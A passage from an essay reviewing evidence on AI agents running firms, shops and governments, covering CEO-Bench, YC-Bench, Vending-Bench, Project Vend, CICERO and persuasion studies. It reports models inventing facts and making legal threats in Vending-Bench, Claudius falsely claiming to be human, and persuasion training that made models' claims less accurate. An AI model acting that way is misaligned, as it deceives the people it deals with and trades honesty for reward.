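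The program's success still shows that a firm could make a lot of money by sticking to a simple plan. But Chen and colleagues give no scores for human players, so we don't know whether an experienced founder would do better than the models on a first attempt.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a perfect player could finish with roughly $2.2 billion, which makes every result look tiny. The estimate assumes that the firm starts ten research projects on the first day, at a total cost of $9.2 million, when it has only $1 million. It is an accounting exercise, as they acknowledge, so it is a poor guide to what a good manager could achieve.

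Three runs on one seed are also too few to rank the models reliably. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes the June version of the study, in which GPT-5.5's best run made $21.3 million but its other two went bankrupt. If we count the bankruptcies as zero, its average was $7.1 million. Fable 5's best result in June was $47.15 million, though some of its requests fell back to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 made $27.8 million in June but only $2.4 million in July, while the rule-based program's result stayed the same. The June models beat the program but the July models didn't, so the comparison can't support a strong conclusion either way.

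Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version, and in July no model made a profit in it, so the length of the full simulation can't be the only difficulty. Fifty days is a harsh limit, because customers pay every 30 days and someone who joins in the third week can pay at most twice. But GPT-5.5 made a profit in the June version, so a profit was possible there.

The harness, the software around a model, affected results a lot, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. When Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used their companies' own coding tools instead of the study's simple harness, they took fewer actions and made less money. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tools' built-in instructions, which were written for software engineering, caused this. A poor score may therefore reflect the harness as well as the model's judgement.

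The simulator also omits some of an executive's most important decisions. According to The Decoder, the researchers use the example of Steve Jobs, who returned to a nearly bankrupt Apple in 1997 and cut its range to four kinds of computer. CEO-Bench represents a product only as a quality score, so a model can choose which customers to serve but can't invent a new product such as the iMac. It also leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance.

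*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes another test named CEO-Bench, which gave five models, most of them small, 13 scenarios about moving money between business units. The models were better at producing valid plans than at judging how bold to be.

### Clients who cheat and a vending machine

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower kind of management by giving 12 models a simulated start-up to run for one year, with $200,000 and a fixed staff. The models choose contracts, assign employees to them and pay salaries that rise with each completed contract. Missing a deadline costs 35 per cent of the contract's advertised price.

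About a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer attractive prices, then increase the amount of work after the model accepts, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The model can identify these clients only from repeated failures on their contracts. Its context includes only its last 20 turns, so it must save anything it will need later in a notes file.

Only three models consistently finished with more than $200,000, and five made a profit on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, at $1.27 million. The Chinese model GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million and cost about an eleventh as much to run. The best models concentrated on one or two reliable clients early. Those clients came to trust the firm, which reduced the work on later contracts by up to half.

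Dishonest clients accounted for 47 per cent of bankruptcies. Half the models accepted these clients' contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random, and in two-thirds of the runs, the notes contained no list of clients to avoid.

The models had enough evidence to tell which clients were dishonest. Suppose a firm fails 20 per cent of honest clients' contracts and 95 per cent of dishonest clients'. If a third of clients are dishonest, one failure raises the chance that a particular client is dishonest from 33 to 70 per cent, and a second raises it to 92 per cent. An executive comparing two acquisition policies might need thousands of cases, but two contracts would usually be enough to identify a dishonest client. Many models failed because they didn't keep a useful record, and He and colleagues found that use of the notes file was the strongest predictor of success.

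In Vending-Bench, a test from the start-up Andon Labs, a model stocks a simulated vending machine and sets its prices. In the first version, published in 2025, every model eventually got into loops of failure and rarely recovered. Some invented facts or made legal threats. In Vending-Bench 2, the current version, Fable 5 turned $500 into an average of about $5,700 in one simulated year, over five runs.

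That is clear progress, but a vending machine gives much quicker feedback than a company. If the price is wrong, sales fall the next day. Chen and colleagues also point out that a language model plays the suppliers, so an agent may get a good deal by making promises that a real supplier wouldn't believe. Once an agent has found good products and suppliers, it can repeat what works, and Fable 5's balance grew fairly steadily, whereas in CEO-Bench its cash rose and fell sharply as it tried new policies.

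If Ngo is right, models with stronger general skills should do better on such tests without special practice. The results fit this so far, since the leading models in CEO-Bench are also among the strongest at other tasks. But developers may have trained these models on environments like Vending-Bench.

These results also predate the newest models. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on long legal assignments in which they must work out what the client needs. GPT 6.2 Astra scores 41.4 per cent on it, and the earlier GPT 6 Astra scores 36.6. Models are therefore still improving at work with loosely defined goals, but a legal assignment doesn't require running a firm for a year. Testing the same models on CEO-Bench with many seeds would be more informative.

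### Shops with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude, which they called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment, Project Vend, began badly. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius lost money, let employees talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. According to Anthropic's account, when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

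Anthropic reported in December 2025 that a second phase had gone much better. The company used newer models and gave Claudius better tools for tracking customers and stock. It also made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks in which the shop sold goods at a loss largely disappeared.

The second phase included an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, whose job was to keep Claudius focused on profit. It approved requests for lenient treatment, such as refunds and discounts, about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought the new procedures had helped more than the chief executive. Since the two agents used similar models, the chief executive probably shared many of Claudius' weaknesses.

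People could still deceive such an agent if they tried. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock. A human shopkeeper would probably have become suspicious much sooner. This is a serious weakness because real businesses have to deal with fraud, but developers can work on it by simulating dishonest customers.

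Andon Labs moved on to a full-sized shop in April 2026. Observer reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna a credit card and $100,000. Luna chose the goods, designed the shop and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that the founders helped with the lease and permits, and that Luna did not schedule anyone for opening day but got one of its new employees to come in at the last minute.

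In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, and that someone had to remind it. A month later, Slashdot's summary of a local journalist's visit described the shop as having no customers and losing money quickly.

It is hard to know how much of this to blame on Luna. Andon Labs chose the site, where the rent alone comes to $270,000 over three years. SFist reports that the founders didn't expect the shop to make much money. New shops with human managers also often fail, and no similar shop nearby has a human manager and the same budget to allow a comparison.

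Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is much more positive, but it covers only the first two weeks. A café run by an AI attracts curious customers at first, but a café's success usually depends on whether people come back after the novelty has gone.

Most of the failures in these shops happened because the agents forgot what they had decided, believed what customers told them or neglected routine jobs, and had little to do with long-range strategy. Project Vend's second phase suggests that better memory and stricter procedures can fix many of these problems without any data from running companies. But strategy only starts to matter once a shop avoids such mistakes, and two shops and a few vending machines are too few to compare strategies.

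### Bargaining and persuasion

Politics also mixes tasks that give quick feedback with tasks that don't. Bargaining can give quick feedback, at least in a game like Diplomacy, where seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

In 2022 Meta's CICERO played 40 games of Diplomacy against people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game. A planning system, trained partly by self-play, predicted the other players' moves and chose CICERO's own. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games then wrote messages that fitted the plan. CICERO's strategy therefore relied on a simulator that its developers could run as often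 as they wanted, not on text prediction alone.

CICERO was less impressive as a negotiator. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) studied two dozen further games with people and concluded that it won mainly through good tactics. Human players were better than CICERO at persuasion and deception. A politician with the same balance of skills would be good at counting votes but worse at persuading people to change theirs.

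General language models can now play complete games of Diplomacy without special training or a separate planning system. Duffy and colleagues built a harness that let them do this in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), and larger models generally did best. This fits the view that general skills carry over to strategy. However, the models mostly played against each other, so the results don't show how they would do against good human players. Diplomacy also has fixed rules and a clear winner, and players learn the outcome within hours or days.

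Models have caught up much further in persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than questionnaire answers because people had to give something up.

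Persuasion is well suited to deep learning. Researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation, so they get results within minutes, and thousands of people can take part at once. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues used such results to train models, which made some of them up to 51 per cent more persuasive.

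But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The experiments rewarded models for changing people's opinions during the conversation, with no later penalty for false claims. A politician who wins an election with false promises may lose the next one. Training on quick results can therefore teach a model to campaign in ways that would harm a long political career, much as rewarding milestones can harm a start-up.

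### Governing

There is little evidence about governing itself, and most of it comes from simulations and games. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce used RL to design income taxes for a simulated economy. Workers gathered materials, traded them and built houses, while a government learned which tax rates best balanced equality and productivity. Its rates did better than a standard formula from economics, even though the workers learned to avoid tax. But the government learned over an enormous number of simulated tax years, and its workers couldn't emigrate, protest or vote it out.

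In *Human-Centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at DeepMind gave groups of players unequal amounts of money and let them choose how much to put into a shared fund. An AI system learned a rule for dividing the proceeds, and a majority of players preferred that rule to several others based on familiar political principles. The system had a direct measure of success because players voted after a few rounds. Real voters judge a government every few years, on hundreds of policies at once, and many of those policies haven't yet had their full effect.

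Longer games are harder. In CivRealm, a 2024 test based on the strategy game Civilization, players develop a society over centuries and deal with rival states. Both RL agents and agents built on language models struggled with the full game. Today's models are much stronger and might do better, but even Civilization can be replayed from the start, unlike real business or politics.

Governments have begun to give AI systems official roles. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister appointed Diella, an AI system, as minister responsible for public procurement. The appointment isn't evidence that Diella does the job well, but auditors could check, because a state awards thousands of contracts. They can compare the prices it pays and the share of projects that finish on time with those of earlier years. This method wouldn't work for a decision like whether to join a currency union, which a government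 rarely makes.

National leadership does seem to involve some skill that a system could learn. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of these deaths had little to do with the economy, yet economic growth often changed afterwards, mainly in autocracies. This resembles the Danish evidence from chief executives' hospital stays. The study shows that leaders affect growth, but nobody can tell from 57 deaths which of a leader's decisions were responsible.

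The arithmetic for companies also applies to countries. Suppose that annual growth varies by four percentage points for reasons unrelated to a policy, and that the policy adds half a point. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain, we would need about 1,000 country-years with the policy and 1,000 without. With 100 countries in each group, that would take ten years, even if their economies were independent and someone could assign the policy at random.

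Governments can run such experiments on a smaller scale, for example by offering a job-training scheme in half their towns. A model could learn from many of these trials and help design the next one. It would still have to rely on other knowledge for decisions that governments can't test this way, such as going to war.
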